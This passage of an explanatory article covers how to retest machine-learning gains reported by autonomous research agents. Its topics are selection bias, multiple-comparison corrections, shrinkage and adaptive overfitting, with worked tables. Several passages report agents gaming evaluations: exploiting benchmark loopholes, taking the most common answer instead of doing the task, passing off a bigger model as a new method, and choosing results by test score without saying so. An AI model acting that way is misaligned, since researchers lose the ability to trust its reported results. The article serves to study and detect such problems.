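# Retesting agent-found gains on fresh data, new seeds and new benchmarks

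## What is being tested again, and why?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and scores machine learning experiments in a loop, with little human help. It is usually a language model with access to a code editor and the processors that run the experiments. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is one of the simplest examples. Its agent repeatedly edits a single training script to improve a single number. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobi Lütke of Shopify let autoresearch run overnight, and that it ran 37 experiments and produced a 19% performance gain.

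A figure like Lütke's is the best result of a search. Scores in machine learning are noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true performance of the method that produced it, which is called selection bias. Some gains are also real on one dataset but absent on another. Researchers therefore retest the winning method under conditions that were not used in the search. For example, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents in an April 2026 Anthropic project raised their main score to 0.97 out of 1, but that another of the agents' better methods gave an improvement within noise on a production model.

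### The agent's loop

The agent starts with a working program, its baseline score and a description of the task. It proposes a change, such as a smaller batch size or a new loss function, and edits the code. It then trains a model with the edited code, for a fixed five minutes in autoresearch, and requests a score. Each method, model or program that the agent submits for scoring is a *candidate*, and each request for a candidate's score on some dataset is an *evaluation call*. If the score beats the current best, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. The agent repeats this cycle until the time or budget runs out, and the best-scoring candidate becomes the reported result.

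O'Reilly published one developer's account of running autoresearch overnight. The agent ran 40 experiments, of which it kept nine and discarded 28, while three crashed. Validation loss (the model's error on data outside its training set) fell by 5.9%. According to the same account, Karpathy's own run produced 20 "genuine improvements" from 700 experiments in 48 hours. The keep-or-discard rule can't establish that an improvement is genuine, because it compares one noisy score with another. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that worked on a question-answering system with its threshold for promoting a change left at the default of zero. In one run, the loop promoted a change that corrected seven answers and broke six.

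Loops differ in how they choose the next step. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) runs one experiment at a time and has to read its own log at the start of each session. Others grow a tree of candidates, or keep a population that they mutate and cross. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 100 scored steps on each of 18 research tasks, and the plain keep-if-better agent almost tied with the best tree search (mean normalised improvements of 0.192 and 0.193). These differences matter little for retesting, because all these designs rank candidates by score and report the top one.

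### Three kinds of dataset

The *search set* is the data whose scores guide the agent's next step. The *selection set* is separate data used only to choose the final candidate after the search. The *sealed set* is data that neither the agent nor the selection step has used, and researchers use it once, to check the final candidate's gain.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) keep all three apart in *AIRA2*. Their agent, from Meta, enters old Kaggle competitions, which are public data science contests. Before the search begins, they reserve 10% of the labelled data as a search set, another 10% as a selection set, and the rest for training. The agent sees its score on the search set but never the labels. The selection set is used only after the search ends, and the competition's own test data serves as the sealed set.

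Many set-ups use fewer. The benchmark of Zou and colleagues uses one validation set for both search and selection, then runs the winner once on a test set that the agent has never seen. The core loop in *MAGNET* (2026) has only one evaluation set, which it uses to find errors, choose the model and decide when to stop. *MAGNET* acknowledges the risk of adaptive overfitting, the error that builds up when earlier scores on a dataset shape later candidates, in a note beside the algorithm and recommends a separate set for final reporting.

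A test set's name is a poor guide to whether it is a search set or a sealed set. Wen and colleagues report scores on a "held-out test set", but their agents could query it without limit, and they acknowledge that it was in effect a validation set. *Regimes* used its held-out questions to decide every promotion, so they were a search set too. *SoL-Pi* (2026) comes closer to using a sealed set. Its agent used development tasks to refine a way of fusing two tool calls into one, froze the final configuration, and only then ran the held-out validation. But if the same held-out tasks are then used to judge a dozen more mechanisms, they gradually become a selection set.

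### The four parts of a reported gain

A study of image classifiers supplies the model for taking a gain apart. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two old benchmarks and asked why a model's error rate on the new images, L_S′, differed from its error rate on the old ones, L_S. Write D for the whole population of images behind the old test set and D′ for the population behind the new one. Then:

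L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, measures how much tuning on the old images has inflated the model's score. The second, the distribution gap, arises if one population is harder than the other. The third, the generalization gap, here means chance variation in which new images were drawn. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is always true, and any change in the score must fall within these three brackets.

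The same device works for a gain, meaning the new method's score minus the baseline's, if one adds a term for training. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Two runs of one method with different seeds give two different scores. So:

reported gain = real effect + training luck + item luck + local effect

*Training luck* is the reported gain minus the average gain over many seeds on the same test items. *Item luck* is that average minus the average gain on an unlimited supply of items from the same source. It includes both chance in which items landed in the test set and the method's adaptation to those items over hundreds of evaluation calls. The *real effect* is the average gain across all the benchmarks and models that the claim covers. The *local effect* is the average gain on the unlimited supply of items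 minus the real effect, and is specific to one benchmark or model.

On this definition, the size of the real effect depends on the claim. A developer who wants one script to run faster doesn't need the speed-up to carry over to other scripts, so for that developer the local effect is as good as real. Announcing a better way to train language models is a much broader claim.

Local effects range from innocent ones, such as a learning rate that happens to suit a small model, to fraudulent shortcuts. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined agents' best solutions to a range of AI research tasks and classed 16 of the 252 (6.3%) as exploiting a loophole specific to the evaluation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a mathematics task in which an agent had to train a strong model with the help of a weak teacher. The agent found that the most common answer to a problem tended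 to be right, so it had the strong model pick that answer every time, without using the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entry.

### Four retests and one example

Different retests detect different sources of error. Training again with new seeds shows whether a gain came from luck in training. Testing on a fresh sample, meaning new items that researchers collect by the same procedure as the old ones, shows whether it came from luck in the choice of test items. A gain may also be local, meaning that it holds only for particular data or a particular model. Checking for this takes two retests, one on a new benchmark for the same ability and one with a larger or different model.

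Suppose a classifier scores 70% with the standard training recipe, and an agent reports a new recipe that scores 74%, based on one training run each. The *surviving share* is the gain in the retest divided by the gain first reported, here 4 points. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Test | What changes | Baseline | Agent's recipe | Gain | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | – | 70.0% | 74.0% | 4.0 | – |
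| New seeds | Ten new training runs per recipe, same test items | 70.0% | 73.0% | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Fresh sample | The same twenty models, new items from the same source | 66.0% | 68.0% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| New benchmark | Another dataset for the same ability, both recipes trained anew | 58.0% | 59.0% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Larger model | Both recipes on a model ten times the size, scored on the fresh items | 81.0% | 81.2% | 0.2 | 0.05 |

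If the retests are large enough to trust, one of the original four points came from luck in training and another from luck in the choice of test items. The remaining two points combine a general effect with one specific to this setting, and the last two rows suggest that much of the gain is specific to this setting. The recipe seems to help small models by about two points on data of this kind, which may still be worth having.

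The baseline has to go through every retest along with the agent's recipe. In the fresh-sample row both scores fell, and the recipe's 68% is now below the baseline's old 70%, so anyone who retested the recipe alone would conclude that it does harm. The same thing happens with real benchmarks. On the new ImageNet images of Recht and colleagues, an older network, ResNet-152, dropped from 78.3% to 67.0%, and a newer one, which had the best original score, dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The newer network looks six points worse if its new score is compared with ResNet-152's old one. When both are scored on the new images, its lead grows from 4.6 points to 5.2, a surviving share of 1.13.

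As that case shows, the share can exceed 1, and it turns negative when the method does harm in the retest. It ignores how much room there was to improve. A gain of 4 points on a baseline of 70% removes 13% of the errors, while a gain of 0.2 points on a baseline of 81% removes 1%. The share is also unstable when the first gain was small. If the original gain was half a point, half a point of noise in the retest shifts the share by 1.0. Zou and colleagues instead use the absolute difference between the normalised gains on the validation and test sets. That avoids the division, but it gives the same 0.02 for two very different outcomes, a gain that shrinks from 4 points to 2 and one that shrinks from 20 to 18.

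### Why passing one retest says little about the next

Every retest changes one thing and holds the others fixed, so it is blind to whatever it holds fixed. A recipe that has adapted to 1,000 particular test items will do well on those items with almost any seed, and a hundred new seeds would all agree. A fresh sample has the opposite blind spot if researchers score only the one model that the agent handed in. A lucky training run can produce a model that really is better than its siblings, on any items, and then the model passes although the recipe behind it is mediocre. (Hence the twenty models in the table.)

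A fresh sample from the same source has the same quirks. The trick with the most common answer would work just as well on new problems from the same collection, and it may also work on problems from elsewhere. Wen and colleagues found that methods which exploited dataset patterns in mathematics and coding also did well on test data that they had deliberately made different from the training data. They therefore recommend entirely new datasets.

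Retesting on a new benchmark does not change the model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) lists among its limitations that the best ideas at small scale may not transfer to larger scales or other datasets, and that its procedure does not test for this.

The evidence on how often gains fail to transfer is mixed. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let two automated search methods see two of three test settings. Scores held steady or rose in the visible settings but fell in the hidden one. In another of the paper's experiments, though, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings shrank for most models as the agents refined their methods.

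A gain can survive all four retests and still have the wrong explanation. Lyu and colleagues found that agents could raise their scores by submitting a bigger model under the name of a new method. Extra size may well help with every seed and on every dataset, so none of the four retests would catch this. Lyu and colleagues instead cap the number of parameters.

### Rerunning the code

Rerunning the agent's code on the same data with the same seed checks whether the number can be reproduced, but it doesn't retest the gain. The code should return 74% again, apart from small differences between machines. Because the rerun uses the same lucky seed, test items and benchmark, it repeats every error in the original gain and can't show how much of that gain is real.

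*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) defines four terms. Work is *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, *replicable* if the same analysis gives that result on new data from a similar source, *robust* if a different analysis, such as a fresh implementation, gives it on the same data, and *generalisable* if the conclusion holds when both the data and the analysis differ. The paper also notes that reusing shared code can repeat its mistakes. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) similarly distinguishes technical, statistical and conceptual replicability, and counts exact repetition of the published numbers as only technical replicability. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) argues that findings can be unreproducible even when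 the methods behind them are perfectly reproducible.

A rerun is still a sensible first check because it takes little effort and catches a different kind of fault. In the developer's account at O'Reilly, a linter (a program that tidies code) was changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file, so the experiments ran with a different setting from the one in the agent's records. The developer noticed only after about four hours of computing. A rerun of the saved code on a clean machine would probably have given a different number.

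Rerunning the agent itself can also test whether its search would succeed again. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separates this question from the quality of the result. On two small tasks with real data, the agent's output was frozen before the final scoring and passed a check against sealed data. Fresh runs with the same kind of feedback reached the same level in 9 of 30 attempts on one task and 16 of 30 on the other. These rates measure how reliably the agent's search succeeds, so a method it finds only one time in three may still pass all four retests.

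## How large a gain can luck produce across many tries?

Suppose an agent makes 150 changes to a question-answering program, and none of them affects its true accuracy of 50%. The agent scores each version on 200 questions and reports the best score. On average, that score is about 59%, so luck alone produces an apparent gain of about nine points.

Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. It is easiest to calculate when the agent fixes all its candidates in advance and their errors are independent. (Feedback between tries, which a research agent normally gets, adds a further error.)

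### From one score to the best of many

A candidate with true accuracy p gets each test item right with probability p. Over n items, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. About 3% of the useless versions, or four to five out of 150, will score 57% or more.

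A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the best of several is usually too high, because it is too low only if all of them are. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all k scores do is F(x)^k, which is smaller. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this to prove that the expected maximum exceeds the expected score of a typical candidate whenever the scores contain any noise.

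How far it exceeds it depends on k. Let M be the largest of k normally distributed errors, each with standard deviation σ, and let t be any positive number. The quantity e^(tM) is one of the k terms e^(tε), so it can't exceed their sum, and each of those terms averages e^(t²σ²/2). The average of e^(tM) is therefore at most k·e^(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e raised to t times the average of M is smaller still. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

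E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k). This value is the usual rule of thumb for how much luck adds to a best score, but it is an upper limit on the average. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tabulates values from which the exact average can be calculated for up to 50 candidates. The two middle columns of the table below are in standard errors.

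| Candidates (k) | Exact expected maximum | √(2 ln k) | Exact inflation, 200 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 6.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 8.0 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 3.17 | 9.4 points |

The rule of thumb is twice too high for two candidates and still a fifth too high for 150, where it gives 11.2 points.

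The inflation grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Tripling them from 50 to 150 adds only 1.4 points. The size of the test matters much more, since quadrupling the number of items halves every figure in the last column. A short search on a small test can therefore produce a larger false gain than a long search on a large one.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this on language models that rewrote their own instructions. The model wrote four rewrites at a time, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out items to get a good estimate of the true gain. They separately analyzed rewrites accepted in the first round, when no earlier score could have affected the result. The loop overstated these gains by an average of 9.1 points with 16 test items, 3.2 with 64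 and 0.1 with 256. Their noise model had implied 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The agreement holds only on average, since in one of the four settings with 16 items the noise model implied 5.9 points and the loop overstated the gain by 1.9.

A keep-if-better rule can inflate a gain even with one candidate. A change that lowers accuracy by exactly one standard error has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. Hu and Tang calculate that when it does, its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard errors too high, so the loop records a gain of about half a standard error for a harmful change.

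These figures are averages, and luck can produce a larger gain in any one search. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives the standard guarantee for k candidates fixed before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores, each measured on n items, lie within √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)) of their true values. For 150 candidates, 200 items and δ = 0.05, that margin is 14.7 points.

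The calculation is most useful before a search begins. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent edit the code and prompts around a fixed language model, and they treated any difference below 0.035 as noise. Single-run scores for a candidate had a standard deviation of 0.023. By the rule of thumb, luck could therefore add as much as 0.05 to 0.06 across 10 to 30 candidates, which is above their 0.035 threshold. They averaged four runs per candidate, which halved that limit to between 0.025 and 0.030.

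### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Real candidates are rarely independent. When an agent changes a learning rate, the new model fails on mostly the same questions as the old one. If the test happens to contain many of those questions, both models score badly and neither gains an advantage over the other.

Suppose the errors of any two candidates' scores have correlation ρ. Each error then splits into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves all the scores together, so it can't affect which candidate wins. Only the private part is left for selection to exploit, and the expected inflation becomes

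σ√(1 − ρ) × (expected maximum of k independent errors)

With ρ = 0.75 the square root is one half, and the 9.4 points in the example fall to 4.7.

This protection requires testing all candidates on the same items. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one language model using a budget of 64 items, either testing every configuration on all 64 or giving each a separate set of eight. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, the best score overstated the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points with shared items and by 18.9 with separate ones. Part of the difference arose because each configuration had eight times as many items in the shared design. Across all their comparisons, including those of small classifiers, sharing items reduced the overstatement by a median factor of 4.9.

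Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found a similar discount in their own software. Their program, Orcetra, searches for the best model for a table of data, and it had been scoring every candidate on the test set and reporting the highest score. The rule of thumb, applied with the standard error of a single model, put the possible inflation at 1.30 points, but they measured only 0.27, about a fifth of that. Part of the gap arises because they measured from the candidate that a separate validation set would have chosen, which was already a good one. Even so, the measured inflation was larger than Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two rivals, which was 0.10 points. When they searched 104 of the datasets again and chose the model on validation data instead of the test set, the share that Orcetra won fell from 37.5% to 32.7%.

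Researchers had reused the same public image-classification test sets for years, far more often than the theory seemed to allow, yet Recht and colleagues found little sign of overfitting. Similarity between models first attracted attention as an explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. On 27.8% of the images all 66 models were right, and on another 4.7% all were wrong, so no model could get ahead of another by luck on nearly a third of the test set.

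The standard guarantee already allowed about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with every score within one percentage point of its true value at 95% confidence. Accounting for the similarity between models raised that number about fourfold. The guarantee covers only models chosen without looking at earlier scores. But Mania and colleagues also measured similarity in an automated architecture search that was guided by earlier scores on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Twenty randomly chosen architectures from that search agreed on 97.5% of images.

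That sounds much closer than 85%, but two models that are each right 97% of the time will agree on most images anyway. For two models of equal accuracy p that agree on a fraction a of items, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − (1 − a)/(2p(1 − p))

With average accuracies of 75.6% for the ImageNet models and 96.8% for the CIFAR-10 search, the correlation is about 0.6 in both cases. That would reduce the luck in a best score by a little over a third, which still leaves far too much to ignore on a 200-item test.

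### How much of a winning gain will a retest find?

So far the candidates have all been equally good. If some are better than others, the search finds better ones, and the winner's gain is partly real and partly luck.

Suppose the true gains of the candidates are spread around zero with standard deviation τ, and each measured gain adds noise with standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, then

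expected gain in a retest = observed gain × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage. With τ = 1 point and σ = 1.5 points, the fraction is 1/3.25, or 0.31, and an observed gain of 4 points shrinks to about 1.2. A candidate really worth 4 points would be four standard deviations above the average, and hardly any are that good. Most observed gains of 4 points come from candidates worth about a point that also had nearly three points of luck, because these are far more common.

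The number of candidates determines how large an observed gain to expect, although it does not appear in this formula. With these values of τ and σ, the best of 50 candidates will show a gain of 4.1 points on average, of which 1.2 are real. The best of 150 will show 4.8, of which 1.5 are real. The longer search finds a slightly better candidate but overstates its gain by 3.3 points instead of 2.9.

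Assuming that true gains average zero favours the agent, because most changes to a working system make it worse. Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite of a simple instruction, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current one, and their average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Shrinkage pulls an observed gain towards the average true gain. If the average change in the example lowered the score by 2 points, the observed gain of 4 would be 6 points above average, and 31% of that difference would be real. The expected gain in a retest would then be slightly below zero.

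The formula requires τ, which can be estimated if the discarded candidates' gains are kept. The variance of all the measured gains is τ² + σ², so subtracting the known noise variance σ² leaves τ². Hu and Tang did this with the logs of one of their runs, then corrected each winner's lead over the average candidate in its round. With 16 test items, the uncorrected leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought the average within 0.6 points of the held-out result. However, an estimate from a single run was imprecise. The normal model also overstated the winners' reliability when a few rewrites were disastrous, because those few inflate τ.

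Selection bias predicts that winning scores will fall on retesting, but it can't explain scores that rise. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared two ways of searching for extra reward signals for training game-playing agents or similar learners. CMA-ES, which concentrates its proposals around earlier high scorers, produced a best score of 0.707, and random search produced 0.610. On fresh seeds, the scores of the three CMA-ES finalists all fell, by 0.096 to 0.179, while those of the three random-search finalists all rose, by 0.022 to 0.108. The random-search winner now scored higher than the CMA-ES winner, 0.632 against 0.596. According to the paper, the two methods had different sets of fresh seeds, which may have differed in difficulty.

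Measuring the winner again is often easier than estimating how much luck raised its score. A score that played no part in choosing the winner has no selection bias, and Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* that one fresh score of the winner is enough for an unbiased estimate. That estimate can still be imprecise. When Hu and Tang rescored the first and last instructions of their loops on 64 unused items, the average error in the reported gain disappeared, but the gain in any single run was still typically off by 5.7 points.

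### Correcting for the number of tests

Researchers often test only whether a candidate beats the baseline at all. They use a p-value, the probability of seeing a gain at least this large if the candidate were no better than the baseline. A candidate customarily passes if its p-value is below 0.05. If 150 useless candidates are tested independently, 7.5 will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰, or 99.95%.

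This chance of at least one false positive among all the comparisons is the *family-wise error rate*. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below a chosen level α by accepting only p-values below α/m, where m is the number of tests. The chance that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so m tests at α/m have at most an α chance of producing a false positive, however the candidates are related. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) added error rates in the same way for an agent that edited its own program. The experimenters wrote down all their tests before the first night, and the tests' error rates summed to at most 0.102. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its episodes on new seeds, against 41.6% for the unchanged one, and that gain passed its test.

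Holm's procedure controls the same error rate and accepts at least as many candidates. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing software built on AI agents, uses Holm's procedure because it has greater power to detect real differences.

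The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the candidates it accepts. To keep this rate at or below α across m candidates, it sorts the p-values, finds the largest j for which the jth smallest is at most jα/m, and accepts the candidates with the j smallest p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

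Here are the six smallest p-values from an invented set of ten candidates, with α = 0.05 and the other four above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
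| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Six candidates pass without a correction, five with Benjamini-Hochberg, three with Holm and two with Bonferroni. The right choice for a set of finalists depends on the consequences of a mistake. A researcher drawing up a shortlist for further tests can tolerate a few false positives, so it is enough to control the false discovery rate, as Benjamini-Hochberg does. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this looser standard to the search for behaviours in AI models. A claim that one particular method works needs the stricter family-wise standard, which Holm and Bonferroni meet.

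Bonferroni and Holm corrections can be stricter than necessary when candidates are similar, because they count a near-copy of an earlier candidate as a new test. Some other procedures estimate the correlation between candidates' results by resampling the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven approaches for AI evaluations, including several of these resampling procedures.

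All these procedures test whether a gain is real, but none of them corrects its size. Even when a candidate passes Bonferroni's limit, its measured gain is too high on average, so the gain needs to be shrunk or measured again with a fresh score.

### Which runs count

The number m has to include every candidate whose score could have made it the winner. Suppose the ten candidates in the table were the best of 150, and the 140 that the agent discarded all had p-values above 0.05. Bonferroni's limit drops from 0.005 to 0.00033, and none of the ten passes. None passes under Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg either.

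Readers of the final write-up often can't tell how many tries were made. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how AI systems that run experiments and write papers choose which result to present. The experimenters gave a system several candidates and, in one condition, reversed their test scores while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. The system chose the candidate with the best training and validation results 78.5% of the time in the normal condition and 43.5% after the reversal. It evidently used test scores to choose, so a paper that presents one method with one test score may not disclose that the method was selected from several.

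Tries by parallel agents all add to the count. If five agents each score 30 useless candidates on the 200-item test, each agent's best score will be about 7 points too high. The best of the five winners will be 9.4 points too high, the same as if one agent had tried all 150. An agent that corrects only for its own 30 tries therefore corrects too little. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a search of about this size in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and they acknowledge that their winning score was biased upwards because it was the best of roughly 150.

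An agent may also not know in advance how many candidates it will test. Online procedures handle this by giving the search an error budget. In alpha-investing, for example, each test uses part of the budget and each accepted discovery restores some of it, so the search can continue without a fixed m. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) cites this line of work. Data reuse is a harder problem than an open-ended count. The usual guarantees also assume that each test uses data that had no influence on the choice of candidate, and Hu and Tang note that an agent breaks this condition when it reuses the same items round after round.

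## Why does feedback from the test set add to the error?

Suppose a test set happens to contain a larger share of geography questions than the population it came from. An agent's first changes help a little with geography and nothing else. They score well, so the agent keeps them and tries more of the same kind. The extra geography questions inflate each new score too, and the agent ends up building its candidates around a chance feature of the sample.

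*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out that the usual guarantee already fails for the second classifier if its developer designed it after seeing the first one's test score. Later candidates then depend on the test items, so the items are no longer a random sample for evaluating them. Adaptive overfitting is the error this adds beyond the selection bias of a search over the same number of candidates fixed in advance.

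### A model made of random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large the error can get with a procedure that learns nothing about the task. On a test of 1,000 yes/no items, for example, an agent could submit 100 lists of random answers. Each list is right on about 500 items, give or take 16. If a list scores below 50%, the agent reverses every answer in it, which puts it above 50%. The agent then takes the majority answer across the 100 lists for each item and submits the resulting list as its final candidate.

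The final candidate scores about 60%, and on fresh items it would score 50%. The best single list scores about 54%. So four of the ten false points are what a best-of-100 search would produce anyway, and the other six come from using the feedback. (Blum and Hardt's own version discards the lists below half instead of reversing them, which gives about 57%.)

They ran their version on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score, as in a Kaggle competition. The combined submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000.

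A cruder method needs no voting. The agent starts from one random list of answers, changes one answer at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) call this a linear scan in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* and use it as a baseline for stronger attacks. A simple research agent also keeps whatever raises the score, but here the changes are meaningless. The table gives the expected apparent accuracy on 1,000 yes/no items.

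| Evaluation calls | Best single list | Linear scan | Majority vote | Any of them on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 50.5% | 53.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 55.0% | 59.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 100% | 78.7% | 50% |

### Where the square root comes from

The score of a random list on n items has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.58 points for 1,000 items. The score's average distance from 50% is 1/√(2πn), or 1.26 points. After the reversals, each list is therefore on average 1.26 points better than chance on these particular items.

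On any one item, each of the 100 lists now has a 51.26% chance of being right, independently of the others. The number of correct votes averages 51.26, with a standard deviation of 5. The average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the halfway mark, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. With more lists, the surplus of correct votes grows in proportion to k but its standard deviation only in proportion to √k. The advantage therefore grows with √k, and as long as k is much smaller than n,

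false gain ≈ (1/π) × √(k/n)

Doubling the false gain from 100 calls takes about 400 calls, but doubling that of the best single list would take roughly two million.

The usual correction fails here. For 101 candidates fixed in advance and 1,000 items, the standard guarantee puts every score within 6.4 points of the truth with 95% confidence, but the majority vote is off by ten. The guarantee adds up the chance of a large error over every candidate that might be scored. The final candidate depends on which of the 100 lists fell below half, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible final candidates, and the guarantee has to cover them all. Its margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is now proportional to k, so the margin also grows with √(k/n) and here comes to 19 points. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) makes a similar argument about information: every choice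 that depends on earlier results uses some information about the data, and the total grows until no useful guarantee on the bias remains.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that is closer to normal data analysis than submitting random answer lists. An analyst has n records with d attributes, all of them pure noise. She checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, then adds the attributes with those signs into a single index. The index has a true average of zero, but its expected average on her dataset is √(2/π) × √(d/n) standard deviations, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation for 100 attributes and 1,000 records. An agent that tests 100 small changes separately and merges all those that seemed to help is doing much the same thing.

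### How many evaluation calls are safe?

Dwork and colleagues asked how many questions about a population an analyst can answer to within a margin τ from a sample of n items. Each question is about the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy. If the analyst fixes all m questions in advance, n has to grow only in proportion to log m / τ², so the number of questions the analyst can answer to within τ grows exponentially with n. If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages over the dataset, n has to grow in proportion to m.

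For instance, with 4,000 test items, the standard guarantee covers about 12 million fixed candidates to within five points, but the majority vote is off by five points after about 100 calls. Doubling the test to 8,000 items raises the number of candidates covered to about six quadrillion, but it raises the number of calls only to about 200.

*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) says that, in the worst case, plain averages give no better accuracy guarantee than splitting the data and using a new part for every question. A test of 10,000 items that answers 100 adaptive questions then has roughly the same guarantee as 100 separate tests of 100 items each.

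Dwork and colleagues proved that adding a little random noise to each average, instead of reporting it exactly, raises the number of adaptive questions that can be answered safely to roughly n². They also found a method that can answer nearly exponentially many, but its running time is exponential in the dimension of the data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can go much beyond n². Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, later proved guarantees for more general questions, including any statistic that barely changes when one item changes.

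Limiting the back-and-forth, for example by having an agent choose its 100 models before it sees any score, doesn't help if the final candidate still depends on the scores. The 100 random lists in the demonstration could all have been written in advance, since only the majority vote used the feedback. Acharya and Suresh (2019) proved in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* that this kind of attack is as strong as any, up to logarithmic factors. A plain grid search is therefore exposed to the same worst case if its models are then combined with weights based on their test scores.

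### Why ordinary research falls short of the worst case

All these results hold even if an analyst uses every score as cleverly as possible to inflate the result, so they limit how bad overfitting can get but don't predict how bad it usually is.

In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting to a reused test set. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had already noticed something similar in a photo-quality competition with 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test items. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, which Blum and Hardt attributed to chance in which items were hard. (They picked the 50 by private score, which tilts the comparison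 a little in that direction.)

One proposed reason for limited overfitting is that real models make similar mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. Mania and colleagues add that models tend to become more alike as they improve, so overfitting can get harder as a field advances.

Another is that many benchmarks have more than two possible answers. With m equally likely classes, a random list is right on only one item in m, and its score varies by only about 1/√(mn). A high score then reveals much less about which answers were right. Feldman and colleagues proved that the worst-case false gain is at most about

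the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n

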